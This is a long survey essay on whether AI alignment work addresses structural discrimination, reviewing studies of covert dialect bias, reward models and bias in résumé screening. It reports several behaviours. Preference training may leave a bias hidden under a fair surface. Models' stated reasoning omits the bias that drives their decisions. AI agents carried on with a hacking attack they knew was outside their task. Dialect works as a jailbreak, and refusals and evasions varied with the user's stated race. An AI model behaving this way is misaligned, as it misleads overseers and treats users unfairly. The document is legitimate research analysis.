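Safety researchers sometimes discuss discrimination explicitly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives biased loan decisions as its first example of a misaligned model with short-term goals. It suggests that part of the model may change the evaluation because of an applicant's protected status. Interpretability researchers can look for such a part, and some have done so in models that screen job applicants.

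In *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, Valenzuela and Harding (2024) also report a mathematical argument from a meeting at Stanford. The computer scientists Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell had proved that, under certain assumptions, if a proxy omits some of the things a person cares about, optimising it for long enough leaves that person arbitrarily badly off, because the process takes resources from the omitted things. Hadfield-Menell pointed out that the proof works equally well if the omitted things matter to other people.

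Suppose a clinic divides 100 hours of nursing time between two neighbourhoods, which get $a$ and $b$ hours, and that the total benefit is

$$U = \ln a + \ln b$$

An equal split gives a benefit of 7.8. If the scheduling software counts only $\ln a$, it will keep moving nurses to the first neighbourhood, and its own score will keep rising while the second neighbourhood loses the care it had before the software. The true benefit falls to 6.8 at 90 hours to 10 and 4.6 at 99 to 1, and it has no lower limit as $b$ approaches zero.

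Some audience members at Stanford doubted that the proof's assumptions fit real systems. The proof treats the things people care about as independent of one another, but if an infection in the second neighbourhood could spread to the first, the software would have a reason to leave some nurses in the second.

The proxy reply has a bigger weakness, which is that it assumes somebody holds a true objective. If the hospital's managers mainly wanted to predict spending, cost was not a proxy and the algorithm did what they intended. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, therefore separate harm that comes from poor training data from harm that comes from powerful people using AI for their own ends. They mention that researchers had found racial bias in IBM's facial recognition software, and that IBM had tested such software within the New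 York Police Department. Better training data might fix the errors, but it would also give the police a more effective tool, which would not satisfy people who object to the police having it.

A defender could say the true objective is whatever justice requires, so that every unjust outcome counts as misalignment. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, objects to this kind of argument. If people can call any harmful result "unintended" afterwards, misalignment explains every failure and nobody can test for it. The target has to be set in advance, and in most hiring or lending systems the institution sets it.

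### Whether AI safety already includes bias

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that AI safety includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. On that definition, work on biased lending and work on AI-assisted terrorism both count.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare a broad definition of AI safety with a narrower one that covers only catastrophes. Most technical safety work, including preference training and interpretability, applies to present systems as much as future ones, so the narrower definition doesn't explain why this work belongs to the field. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from. The narrower definition also rules out some useful projects before anyone has compared their merits, and it may help companies talk about safety while they resist regulation. Harding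 and Kirk-Giannini want AI laboratories to stop separating their "ethics" and "safety" teams.

This is an argument about what the field should be, and they acknowledge that it often works differently in practice. They also concede that questions about power and legitimacy don't fit naturally into the language of harm. In an example from Himmelreich and Lim, an employer secretly tracks its workers' diet and exercise, then uses the data to serve them healthier lunches. The workers benefit, but they still have a serious complaint. So the definition counts a biased loan model as an AI safety problem but leaves out some of what structural critics care about.

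### One model behind many decisions

Another reply questions the distinction between models and social structure. The philosopher John Rawls held that justice is mainly about a society's "basic structure", meaning its major institutions taken together. Himmelreich and Lim report that Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2022 that AI is now part of this structure because it increasingly affects how rights and advantages are distributed. If so, a model's default behaviour is one of the background conditions people face when they look for a job or a home.

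Scale matters because a widely used model can repeat the same error across many decisions. Suppose ten managers each have a 30 percent chance of rejecting a good applicant for some irrelevant reason, and their errors are independent. The chance that all ten reject her is about six in a million. If all ten instead rely on one model with the same 30 percent chance of error, the chance that all ten reject her is 30 percent. Correcting that model would remove the error from all ten decisions, which no single manager could do.

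But the calculation assumes the ten employers use the model the same way. They may write different instructions, and the shared defaults matter less the more those instructions determine the result. Correcting a model also doesn't create jobs or apartments, though it can narrow the gap between groups.

Himmelreich and Lim consider it an open question whether AI belongs to the basic structure. Defenders of model-level work have reason to be cautious about insisting that it does. Himmelreich and Lim argue that justice requires people who hold power to be able to justify it to those who live under it, so a company whose defaults are part of the social structure would owe Lakisha a justification even if its model treated her well. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson have asked on whose terms such companies pursue safety.

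### Preventing some of the harm

The most modest reply is that preventing some discrimination is worthwhile even if its causes remain. An applicant who gets an interview because engineers removed a bias is better off, whatever happens to the housing market.

Himmelreich and Lim's account of structural injustice strengthens this reply. They stress that small disadvantages accumulate. Small advantages should accumulate too, since a first job would give Lakisha the experience she needs for her next application.

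In *Perspectives on the Social Impacts of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Liu (2023) argued that RLHF could reduce bias at several stages of development, because a diverse group of raters could counteract skewed data. Liu called it an important tool for "combating systemic inequality issues". The evidence was preliminary work on models' outputs and included no measurements of inequality. Less biased text reduces inequality only if it changes what employers, landlords and others decide. Liu also warned that people could use RLHF to spread prejudice, and that its effects depend on whose values the model learns.

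There is some evidence for the smaller claim that changing what goes into training can affect a measured bias. Valenzuela and Harding describe an experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a model. A model trained on the public's principles performed as well as one trained on Anthropic's and showed slightly less bias on a standard test.

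Critics can answer that removing a bias in one place may only move it elsewhere. Young makes a similar point about clothing factories, where activists rarely demand that a sweatshop close, because two more are likely to open in its place. It is unclear whether discrimination works this way. Little changes if ten employers drop a biased model and their managers go back to hiring friends, but some people gain if the employers correct the model and keep using it.

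### Responsibility without blame

Young's theory of responsibility gives model builders a different reason to act. She contrasts two ways of assigning responsibility. Under the *liability model*, which is familiar from law, responsibility falls on a particular person or organisation whose voluntary actions caused a harm. Young does not want to abandon this model, which suits cases such as a factory manager breaking labour law. But it works badly when thousands of people contribute to a result that none of them intended.

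She describes how the American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes made in the Philippines. An importer passed specifications to an exporter, which hired a contractor. The contractor organised smaller factories and people sewing at home. The retailer could truthfully say that it employed none of the workers.

Under Young's *social connection model*, everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares responsibility for changing it. This responsibility is mainly about the future and doesn't imply guilt. Himmelreich and Lim compare it to accidentally spilling water on someone's laptop. You aren't to blame, but you may still have to pay for the repair.

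AI hiring tools often have a supply chain in which one company trains a model, another builds a screening product on it, and an employer buys the product. Under Young's account, the model's developer cannot dismiss the employer's rules as someone else's concern. The account also suggests that the developer's share of the responsibility may be large. As *Why the Social Connection Model Fails* summarises the theory, what each participant should do depends on its power, privilege, interest and ability to act with others. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) adds a distinction from the political theorist Maeve McKeown, who calls a structural injustice "avoidable" when powerful agents could change it but don't, and holds that these agents have a moral responsibility to act.

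*Why the Social Connection Model Fails* argues that taking part in an unjust process is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a duty to change it. If so, a developer's duty might rest on its power alone.

Either way, this argument helps the defenders less than it first seems. Young asks participants to join with others to change the process, and McKeown, in *Individuals as Agents of Justice*, concludes that people's responsibility for justice requires them to take part in global civil society. A developer can do both while training a better model, but training the model doesn't accomplish either. A developer might also take steps that aren't alignment techniques, such as requiring its customers to record how many people they select from each group, or supporting a law that makes them publish the figures.

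### Casper's case for institutions

Advocates of wider alignment accept much of the critique and build on it. In *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* (2025), the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper argues that alignment would be enough for safety only under two conditions, both of which he doubts. The combined effects of many systems and decisions would have to be incapable of causing a catastrophe, and the people in control of AI would have to be reliably benevolent and responsible.

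The essay compares AI with nuclear technology, which usually does what its operators want, whether that is producing electricity or destroying cities. The danger of nuclear war remains because of institutions, and better engineering won't end it. Casper therefore wants the safety community to prioritize government capacity, transparency, accountability and disaster preparedness. The essay also points out that AI companies benefit when people fear the technology rather than the companies.

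Casper's two conditions, though written about catastrophes, also apply to discrimination. A well-aligned hiring model would be enough to prevent it only if every employer meant well and no injustice arose from many employers using similar rules. In the internship example, the second condition fails even though no one has bad intentions.

Casper argues in part that safety is not a property of a model, a view that Cullen O'Keefe has disputed. One commenter on Casper's essay, who works on technical alignment, said that hardly anyone in the field believes alignment is enough, and noted that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early centre of such work, had switched to governance. Casper replied that large parts of the community still act as if alignment were enough. The commenter also compared alignment with the strict precautions that laboratories use for dangerous viruses, arguing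 that these were worth inventing even though some laboratories ignore them, and that other people can campaign for their use. Casper agreed that such precautions should exist and said the complaint was about how much attention alignment gets.

In the same exchange, Casper thought it more likely than not that alignment was already good enough for safety. That now looks doubtful. Großmann cites an investigation by METR, an independent AI evaluator, into a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AI agents recognised that the attack was outside their intended task but carried on. Casper's argument for stronger institutions doesn't depend on his optimism about alignment, however, and is arguably stronger without it.

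### Full-stack alignment and thick models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes simultaneously aligning AI systems and institutions with what people value. Its co-authors include Kasirzadeh, who had criticised fairness metrics, and Gabriel.

Their main diagnosis is that values get lost on the way up through institutions. For example, a person joins a social network to find meaningful connection, but the platform measures daily active users, advertisers count ad views, and investors look at quarterly revenue. Compulsive scrolling then looks like success because nobody is measuring connection.

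Edelman and colleagues think preference training has a similar defect. A preference records which option someone chose but not why. A person who puts career before family may be ambitious or giving in to pressure, and the choice looks the same either way. Written principles don't solve this either. If a student asks for answers to a take-home exam, the instruction to "be helpful" could support giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the ideas without solving the problems.

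Their alternative is a "thick" model of value, which represents a value together with an account of what makes it a value. It might record what the value is for, how it relates to other values, or which shared practice it belongs to. They compare such a model to a grammar, which restricts how people form sentences without determining what they say.

The most developed example is Moral Graph Elicitation, by Oliver Klingefjord and others. In one case, a language model interviewed people about how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. It asked what they would pay attention to in choosing a response. Someone who began with a rule from the Bible might end by wanting the girl to be able to consult trusted mentors. Participants then judged whether a person would become wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation. Their judgments form a graph, which an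 algorithm uses to pick the values that the group considers wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 percent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

Edelman and colleagues suggest an institutional change in which AI "market intermediaries" would bargain on behalf of thousands of consumers at once. An intermediary would pay an AI assistant company according to how much the lives of the company's customers improved by the customers' own standards. This would change what companies earn money for, as well as how their models answer.

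The proposal suits cases where an institution misunderstands what people want. It is less clear how it would help Sandy, whose landlord knows she wants a home and still requires a deposit. Their interests conflict, and a richer description of her values would not change that. The intermediaries might help people who buy something together, but a job applicant isn't the employer's customer. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few existing implementations.

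*Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (2026) makes a related criticism, that some earlier attempts to include society in AI alignment reduce all values to those of individuals, or to a sum of them, and so can't explain how social forces formed those values. Edelman and colleagues try to avoid this by modelling shared norms and social roles. But shared norms can also contribute to structural injustice. The belief that suburbs are safer, for example, helped price Sandy out of them.

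### Großmann on aligned systems and harmful societies

Großmann, a researcher at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, argues that human values don't provide a single stable target, that nobody can guarantee a complex system will meet a target in every situation, and that even solving both problems would not prevent serious harm to society. The last claim is the most relevant to structural injustice. Großmann writes that "alignment does not compose", meaning that combining aligned systems, or placing one in an institution, doesn't guarantee a good result.

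One example is predictive policing, where software uses recorded crime to decide where to send officers. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but by chance the records show 11 crimes in one and 9 in the other. Each day the police send their one spare patrol to the district with more recorded crime, and the patrol finds one crime wherever it goes. After a hundred days the records show 111 and 9, so the first district has over 92 percent of recorded crime, even though every entry is accurate. Großmann cites a 2018 study by Danielle Ensign and others, which showed that this runaway loop can occur even if the police record crime accurately wherever they go.

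However, the example doesn't fully support the conclusion. Recorded crime is a proxy for crime, and a careful designer could divide the number of crimes found by the number of patrols, which would show that the districts have equal crime. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* uses much the same feedback loop to illustrate a badly chosen objective. So defenders of alignment techniques can cite this case too, although the police would still have to adopt the correction.

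Großmann's evidence from groups of AI agents is harder to attribute to one bad proxy. In a 2026 study by Shen and others, teams of agents built from models trained to follow Anthropic's ethical principles achieved business goals more effectively than single agents, but followed those principles less well. Großmann acknowledges that none of the studies showed the individual agents to be perfectly aligned beforehand. The studies show only that present safety training doesn't reliably carry over to groups.

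Großmann still sees value in alignment research and wants it to complement political and institutional work. He recommends spending money now on monitoring AI's effects, holding the people who deploy it accountable, and making institutions more resilient.

### Whether a wider word changes the work

Structural critics have reason to be wary of this agreement, because researchers can start calling their work "sociotechnical" without changing their methods or what their employers fund. Edelman and colleagues share some of this worry, and warn that "sociotechnical alignment" could become an umbrella term that gives developers and policymakers little guidance.

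*Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), a review of such research, offers some support. It found 75 papers that treat alignment as optimising a model's behaviour for goals such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and another 45 about measuring and reducing bias in language models. The field therefore includes work on bias, but much of that work still treats the model as the thing to fix. The review also found that researchers often don't state the moral basis of their goals.

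*Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) proposes to supplement methods that correct behaviour, such as RLHF, with the design of "institutions", by which it means the boundaries, competition and costs among modules inside an AI system. This may be good engineering, but it does not change the position of employers or landlords.

Paper counts are a poor measure of budgets, because a company could fund important institutional work without publishing any of it. A better test would be whether developers give staff the money and authority to refuse a customer, change a product's purpose or pay for an outside audit.

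### What the evidence has to decide

Few people in this dispute think that aligned models would be enough to end discrimination, or that a model's behaviour makes no difference. The main disagreements are about these questions:

1. Does preference training remove a bias, or does it teach a model to stop expressing the bias openly while still acting on it?
2. Can interpretability find the part of a model that causes unfair decisions, and does suppressing it still work with the instructions that real employers write?
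3. Can tests before release predict discrimination that appears only once an organisation is using the model?
4. Where investigators have found discrimination in deployed systems, how much came from the model's own behaviour, and how much from the chosen target, the data, the rules or the staff?
5. When developers correct a model, do institutions go on to change their other practices, or do they treat the correction as a reason to stop looking?
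6. Do the people whom a model affects have any real influence over its values, or do developers mainly use claims of alignment to defend choices they have already made?

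## Whether preference training removes bias or hides it

Raters seldom prefer an answer that insults a racial group, so preference training makes such answers rare. Its effect is less clear when a prompt never mentions race. A model's bias is *overt* if it appears when a prompt names a group, and *covert* if it appears when the prompt only signals the group, for example through the way someone writes. The charge that alignment is cosmetic rests largely on evidence that training reduces overt bias but not covert bias.

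### The same message in two dialects

In 1960 the psychologist Wallace Lambert and others played people recordings of two languages and asked them to judge the speakers. Because the message stayed the same, any difference in the judgments reflected attitudes to the language. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) describes a 1999 version with real landlords. One speaker phoned them in standard American English, African American English and Chicano English. In mostly white areas, calls in the last two dialects led to substantially fewer appointments.

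*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted this technique to language models under the name matched-guise probing. African American English is a dialect with its own consistent grammar. One tweet written in it begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and the standard English version begins "I am so happy". The researchers put each version into a prompt that didn't mention race, such as "A person who says ... tends to be", and recorded the probability the model assigned to words like "lazy" or "intelligent" coming next.

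For a word $x$ and $n$ pairs of tweets, the score is

$$q(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(x \mid a_i)}{p(x \mid s_i)}$$

where $a_i$ is the prompt with the African American English tweet and $s_i$ is the prompt with the standard English one. A score of zero means that dialect makes no difference on average. A score of 0.18 means that the word is typically about 20 percent more likely after the African American English version.

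Hofmann and colleagues used 2,019 pairs of texts matched in meaning across the two dialects. They also ran the test on 2,000 tweets in each dialect that were not matched in meaning, since people who speak differently often talk about different things. Their main figures combine the two settings, so some of the measured gap may come from topic rather than dialect, although they report consistent results across the two.

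### Jobs, verdicts and human feedback

Hofmann and colleagues tested twelve versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They took their adjectives from a series of studies, begun in 1933, of Americans' stereotypes. When a prompt named Black people, GPT-4's top adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". When the prompt quoted African American English without mentioning race, they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Across the models, the associations with the dialect were more negative than any recorded in the human studies.

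The researchers then tested whether dialect affected the models' decisions. The models linked African American English least with jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist, and most with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard. In a hypothetical trial where the defendant's tweet was the only evidence, they favoured conviction in 68.7 percent of cases when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1 percent when it was in standard English. For a defendant already guilty of first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7 percent of cases for African American English and 22.8 percent for standard English. These figures show that dialect can affect a model's choice, but they are little guide to how much it would do so with a full case file, since no court would decide a case on a tweet alone.

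Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, to see the effect of human feedback. The table gives the average favourability of each model's top adjectives, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| | GPT-3 (no human feedback) | GPT-3.5 (human feedback) |
|---|---|---|
| Race named | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Race signalled by dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The overt associations improved greatly, but the small change in the covert ones was not statistically significant. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback teaches models to "mask their racist attitudes on the surface".

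One pair of models is weak evidence for this conclusion. OpenAI also trained GPT-3.5 to imitate written answers, so human comparisons were not the only difference, and the test used too few measurements to rule out a modest change in covert bias in either direction. The results also fit equally well with training having left the covert bias untouched, rather than having added a disguise, as the word "mask" suggests. On this account, raters marked down answers that were rude about Black people, nothing in the data concerned dialect, and the penalty for drifting from the original model kept the rest of its behaviour roughly the same. If so, training aimed at covert bias might still work.

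### Training the same model in several ways

In *Aligning to What?* (2025), Barnhart, Bafghi and colleagues did the training themselves, which avoided the problem of comparing two commercial models. They trained the base version of Llama 3 8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers. They used DPO, the related method ORPO, and RLOO, which uses a reward model and reinforcement learning. They repeated Hofmann's tests after each method.

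The base model linked both very unfavourable and very favourable traits with African American English, and neutral ones with standard English. None of the three methods changed this pattern much. Barnhart and colleagues describe "only marginal changes" overall and say that preference training amplified covert bias in some cases. They got similar results with Mistral 7B as the base model, with two other sets of preference data, and with three passes through the data instead of one. Preference training changed overt associations more easily.

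When the researchers applied DPO directly to the base model, its trait scores on matched texts shifted by 0.175 on average. The average shift was only 0.053 when they first taught the model to follow instructions, as developers usually do. These figures include changes for better or worse, so they show only that the earlier step made the associations harder to change.

The team also had GPT-3.5 translate about 75,000 of the training examples into African American English, in case the model only needed more exposure to the dialect. The overall pattern persisted, which is perhaps unsurprising, because data written entirely in one dialect can teach a model which answers people prefer, but not that speakers of different dialects deserve the same judgment.

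Meta's own Llama 3 Instruct, which had far more training, came closest to treating favourable and unfavourable traits alike on matched texts. However, it linked nearly all the traits more strongly with standard English, which Barnhart and colleagues count as a new bias. Heavy training can evidently change covert associations, though the result here was still undesirable.

The researchers acknowledge that they trained a small set of added weights rather than the whole model, and that their preference data targeted harmlessness and safety in general, not covert bias. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary preference training on small models does not remove covert bias as a side effect, but it did not test training designed to remove it.

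### Reward models that misread dialect

Preference training could also make bias worse if the reward model handles dialect badly. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They used rule-based software to convert the text to African American English, then checked whether each model still picked the better answer. All 17 did worse, by about four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12.

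One of their examples is a request for a partner's iPhone PIN. In standard English, the reward model preferred a refusal. After the translation removed a couple of small words from the question, the model preferred the answer "1234".

The reward models also gave higher scores to standard English answers than to machine translations of the same answers into African American English. The effect sizes ran from 0.44 to 1.03, measured as Cohen's *d*, the average difference divided by the standard deviation (0.2 is usually considered small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large). But clumsy translation may have lowered the scores. On pairs of texts written by people, nine of the 17 models scored African American English higher, six scored standard English higher, and two showed no clear difference. That test is also flawed, because the texts were mostly tweets with no prompt, which reward models don't normally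 score.

All 17 reward models scored replies in standard English higher, even when the prompt was in African American English. Users may not object to this. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy than one that didn't.

The loss of accuracy is the more worrying result, because if the reward model is worse at recognising good answers in African American English, the language model it trains will learn less about how to help people who write that way. Whether the language model will also judge those people more negatively is a separate question, because scoring a reply is a different task from judging the person who asked.

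### Newer models and familiar tests

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, between January and March 2026. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short texts, such as whether the person described was hireable. This is closer to how a company might use a model than reading next-word probabilities.

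In one experiment, Törnberg swapped the names in 211 short biographies. All 19 models rated people with Black names hireable slightly more often than people with white names, by 3 percentage points on average. In the other, the models read the same text in standard English and in African American English. All 19 rated the writer less hireable in African American English, by about 30 points on average, and the gap was statistically significant for 14 of them. Sixteen models also rated the writer less intelligent.

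A name like Lakisha signals race without stating it, as dialect does, yet the two signals had opposite effects on hiring. Törnberg's explanation is that people can easily spot a lower score for Lakisha than for Emily on an identical text, so developers correct for it, while hardly anyone checks for dialect. If that is right, training has reduced the biases that auditors usually test for, whether overt or covert. Even the correction for names looks narrow, because 18 of the 19 models judged people with Black names to be less self-disciplined.

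Törnberg had no versions of these models from before their preference training, so the explanation is a guess, though a good one. The dialect figures for hiring come from only 15 pairs of introductions that Törnberg constructed from a list of grammatical features. Many people who speak African American English would write a job application in standard English, so this bias would not affect them there, although it might in a transcribed interview. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have released stronger ones since.

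### Prejudice or unfamiliarity

Some gaps in these tests may not come from stereotypes. Abdullah and Orji ran matched-guise tests on ten open models, asking about possible tenants, neighbours and roommates. Negative adjectives were about 17 percent more likely on average after African American English, an effect size of 0.18. They then replaced the dialects with a trivial difference, comparing a person who likes red with one who likes blue. The models' scores also differed between these two people, and the dialect gap was only modestly larger.

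African American English also raised the probability of opposite adjectives, such as both "dirty" and "clean" for a roommate who wrote in it. The models predicted the dialect poorly, with an average perplexity (higher means harder to predict) of 243, compared with 71 for standard English. Nigerian Pidgin, at 195, also attracted more negative adjectives, while formal Nigerian English, which had the lowest perplexity, attracted fewer than standard American English. Some of the measured bias may therefore arise because the text is unlike most of the models' training data.

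Unfamiliarity probably doesn't fully explain the results, though, since "dirty" rose more than "clean". Hofmann and colleagues tested whether their models were reacting to dialects in general, or to any departure from standard English, and found that neither adequately explained the results. They also found that larger models predicted African American English better but showed more covert prejudice against its speakers.

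Engineers would need different remedies for the two causes. More text in the dialect should make it less surprising, but could strengthen the stereotype if the text includes parodies of the dialect's speakers, which Hofmann and colleagues give as an example of the stereotypes in web text.

### When naming a group makes things worse

*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found that people who state their race do not always get fair treatment, as they would if training had removed overt bias. The study, which covered over 24,000 responses, asked two open models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-VL-8B, to complete sentence openings from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics. Some prompts introduced the user as a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. Others had no introduction and gave the instruction in African American English, Singapore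 English or standard English.

Qwen never refused. Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse after an introduction as Black than after one as white. Of the 1,743 failures to complete the sentence that were counted as refusals, only 38 cited a policy. The rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt.

Haq and Saldías also report that dialect works as a "jailbreak", reducing refusals to almost nothing. Their counts support this for Singapore English, which drew only 16 evasive answers from Gemma out of roughly 2,200 prompts. The instruction in African American English drew 116, slightly more than the 95 for standard English with no introduction. That is a reduction only compared with the 630 evasions Gemma gave the man who introduced himself as Black. By subtraction, the white and Singaporean introductions drew 848 evasions between them, which suggests that any introduction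 tended to make this model more evasive. Even so, Gemma treated the Black and white introductions differently, which is an overt bias.

The answers to dialect prompts were also more negative in tone, but by less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The only dialect in the prompts was a single invented instruction that opened with "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", so the study is limited evidence of how the models respond to real speakers.

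In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026), three models rated matched tweets in different dialects on twelve traits, from intelligence to laziness. The gap between dialects grew when a model saw both tweets at once. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size rose by about half. Labelling the dialects widened the gap further for two of the three models when they compared tweets, but made two of the three less biased when they rated each tweet alone. Recruiters who use a model to draw up a shortlist are asking it to compare applicants, so tests that show it one applicant at a time may understate the bias.

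### Reasoning, and training aimed at the bias

Covert bias can sometimes be changed. Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues used a different kind of test, adapted from the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair social groups with good or bad words. They gave models a list of words about careers and families and had them put a name, such as Ben or Julia, next to each. According to Haq and Saldías, GPT-4 showed little or no bias on standard tests that ask about groups openly, but significant bias on this one. *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that the scores helped to predict the decisions models made.

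Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the test on fifteen stereotypes, with and without letting models reason before they answered. The score is 1 if every pairing follows the stereotype and 0 if the pairings are balanced. Reasoning lowered Claude Opus 4.1's score from 0.59 to 0.18, so the share of stereotypical pairings fell from about 79 to 59 percent. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 0.41 and its reasoning model o3 scored 0.13, though the two models may differ in other ways. The scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed.

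Reasoning did not weaken comparable associations unrelated to social groups, so it may let a model apply what alignment training taught it about stereotypes once it has recognised one. The stereotypes that shrank most, such as the one linking race with guilt, are also among the best known. Dialect may be harder to recognise, and Törnberg found that models including GPT-5, which can reason before it answers, rated dialect speakers as less hireable.

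Kondapally and colleagues tried to remove the bias directly by training Llama 3.1 8B to give African American English versions of tweets the same ratings it had given the standard English versions. When the trained model rated tweets one at a time, the gap between dialects shrank for about half of the traits and grew for others, and the paper gives conflicting lists of which ones improved. When the model compared tweets side by side, the gap grew for eight of the twelve traits. This is weak evidence, from one small model, that direct training helps, but the method at least tries to train on the right thing.

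### A failure of training or a limit of the method

Standard preference training compares two answers to the *same* prompt, whereas a matched-guise test compares a model's answers to two *different* prompts. A model can therefore agree with the raters on every comparison and still treat two speakers differently. Raters could correct this indirectly by rejecting harsh judgments of people who write in African American English, but only if they see such examples.

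That is a limit of the usual training method, not of training in general. A developer can add pairs of prompts, as Kondapally and colleagues did, and penalise differences between the model's responses to them. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) argue for a deeper limit in *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, that no RLHF system can be computationally tractable, robust and representative of the world's values all at once. Even if they are right, treating two dialects alike requires much less than representing everyone's values.

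The more serious obstacle is practical. Developers seem to have corrected the effect of names on hiring, but dialect needed a separate correction, and a college, postcode or hobby might too. Barnhart and colleagues ask how anyone can assemble training data about something the text leaves out. Linguists can do this for dialect by writing the same sentence in two dialects, but other signals of group membership may have no such direct equivalent.

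On present evidence, the critics are largely right that alignment has made only cosmetic changes to dialect bias. But this doesn't support the strong version of their argument, which depends on the model's own behaviour adding almost nothing to the harm. In Törnberg's experiment, the content of the text is fixed and there is no employer with its own rule, so the 30-point gap in hiring judgments came from the model. The stereotype came from a society whose landlords were hanging up on Black callers long before language models existed, but an engineer who removed it from the model would still improve some applicants' chances with the same employer. The number of applicants is unknown because none of these experiments followed a real person to a real decision.

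## What interpretability can and cannot do about discrimination

Engineers who train a model to ignore dialect may leave it sensitive to names, colleges or postcodes. If the model represents an applicant's race in much the same way whichever clue it infers race from, engineers could use interpretability to find that representation and neutralise it once, rather than correct for each clue separately. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested this approach on models that screen job applicants. Its results are the best evidence so far that an alignment technique can remove a bias from a decision that employers already use AI to make.

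### Anti-bias instructions and a careers page

Karvonen, an independent researcher, and Marks, who works at Anthropic, started with a test that models already passed. They gave each of 111 real résumés from IT workers names and pronouns that signalled a Black or white, male or female applicant, then asked the model whether to interview the person. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of the law to several paragraphs on fairness. With these instructions, the average gap between Black and white applicants was 2 percentage points or less in all seven models.

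Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and text from its careers page. With text from Meta's careers page, the gap for Mistral Small 24B, an open model, rose from 2 points to nearly 12. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of about 7 to 9 points. On average, the models favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men, though the gender gap was usually smaller. The researchers suspected that the page's language about diversity caused the gaps, but the gaps were about as large after they deleted it.

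Asking commercial models to explain their reasoning before answering cut the average racial gap to 4 points or less. The gap rose again to between 5 and 8 points when the prompt also said to interview only the top 10 percent of candidates. An employer would have trouble predicting which combination of details causes a problem. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes a similar failure in Japanese, where five models favoured women even when told to disregard names and gender.

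The models' written reasoning didn't reveal the bias. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 received the same résumé, from someone with long experience in military IT, under the names Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. It recommended interviewing Williams, describing the skills as "transferable", and rejected Baker, partly for an "outdated resume format". Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which changing the name or pronoun had reversed this model's decision, and none of the explanations mentioned race or gender.

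Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, reused the résumés in an automated search for factors that affect decisions without appearing in the reasoning. They found unstated gender bias in five of seven models and unstated racial bias in five. These biases were mostly 3 to 5 points and again favoured women and Black applicants. In other cases the models mentioned gender or race, even if only to dismiss it. The search also found that one model favoured applicants who spoke Spanish, a preference the earlier study hadn't looked for.

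On simpler prompts, newer models show small gaps or none. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested fourteen models on about 24,000 pairs of applications each, based on real job postings. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 points. Later models showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by 3 points at most, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap by race or gender. But the prompts did not include careers-page text or a demand for the top 10 percent, so these models might still fail the harder test.

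### Moving everyone to the midpoint

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents each word or piece of a word as a list of numbers, called activations. The list defines a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in that space, and points further along that direction represent the concept more strongly.

Karvonen and Marks used a separate set of invented scenarios, about decisions such as hiring and credit, to look for directions for race and gender. For race, the procedure has four steps at each layer.

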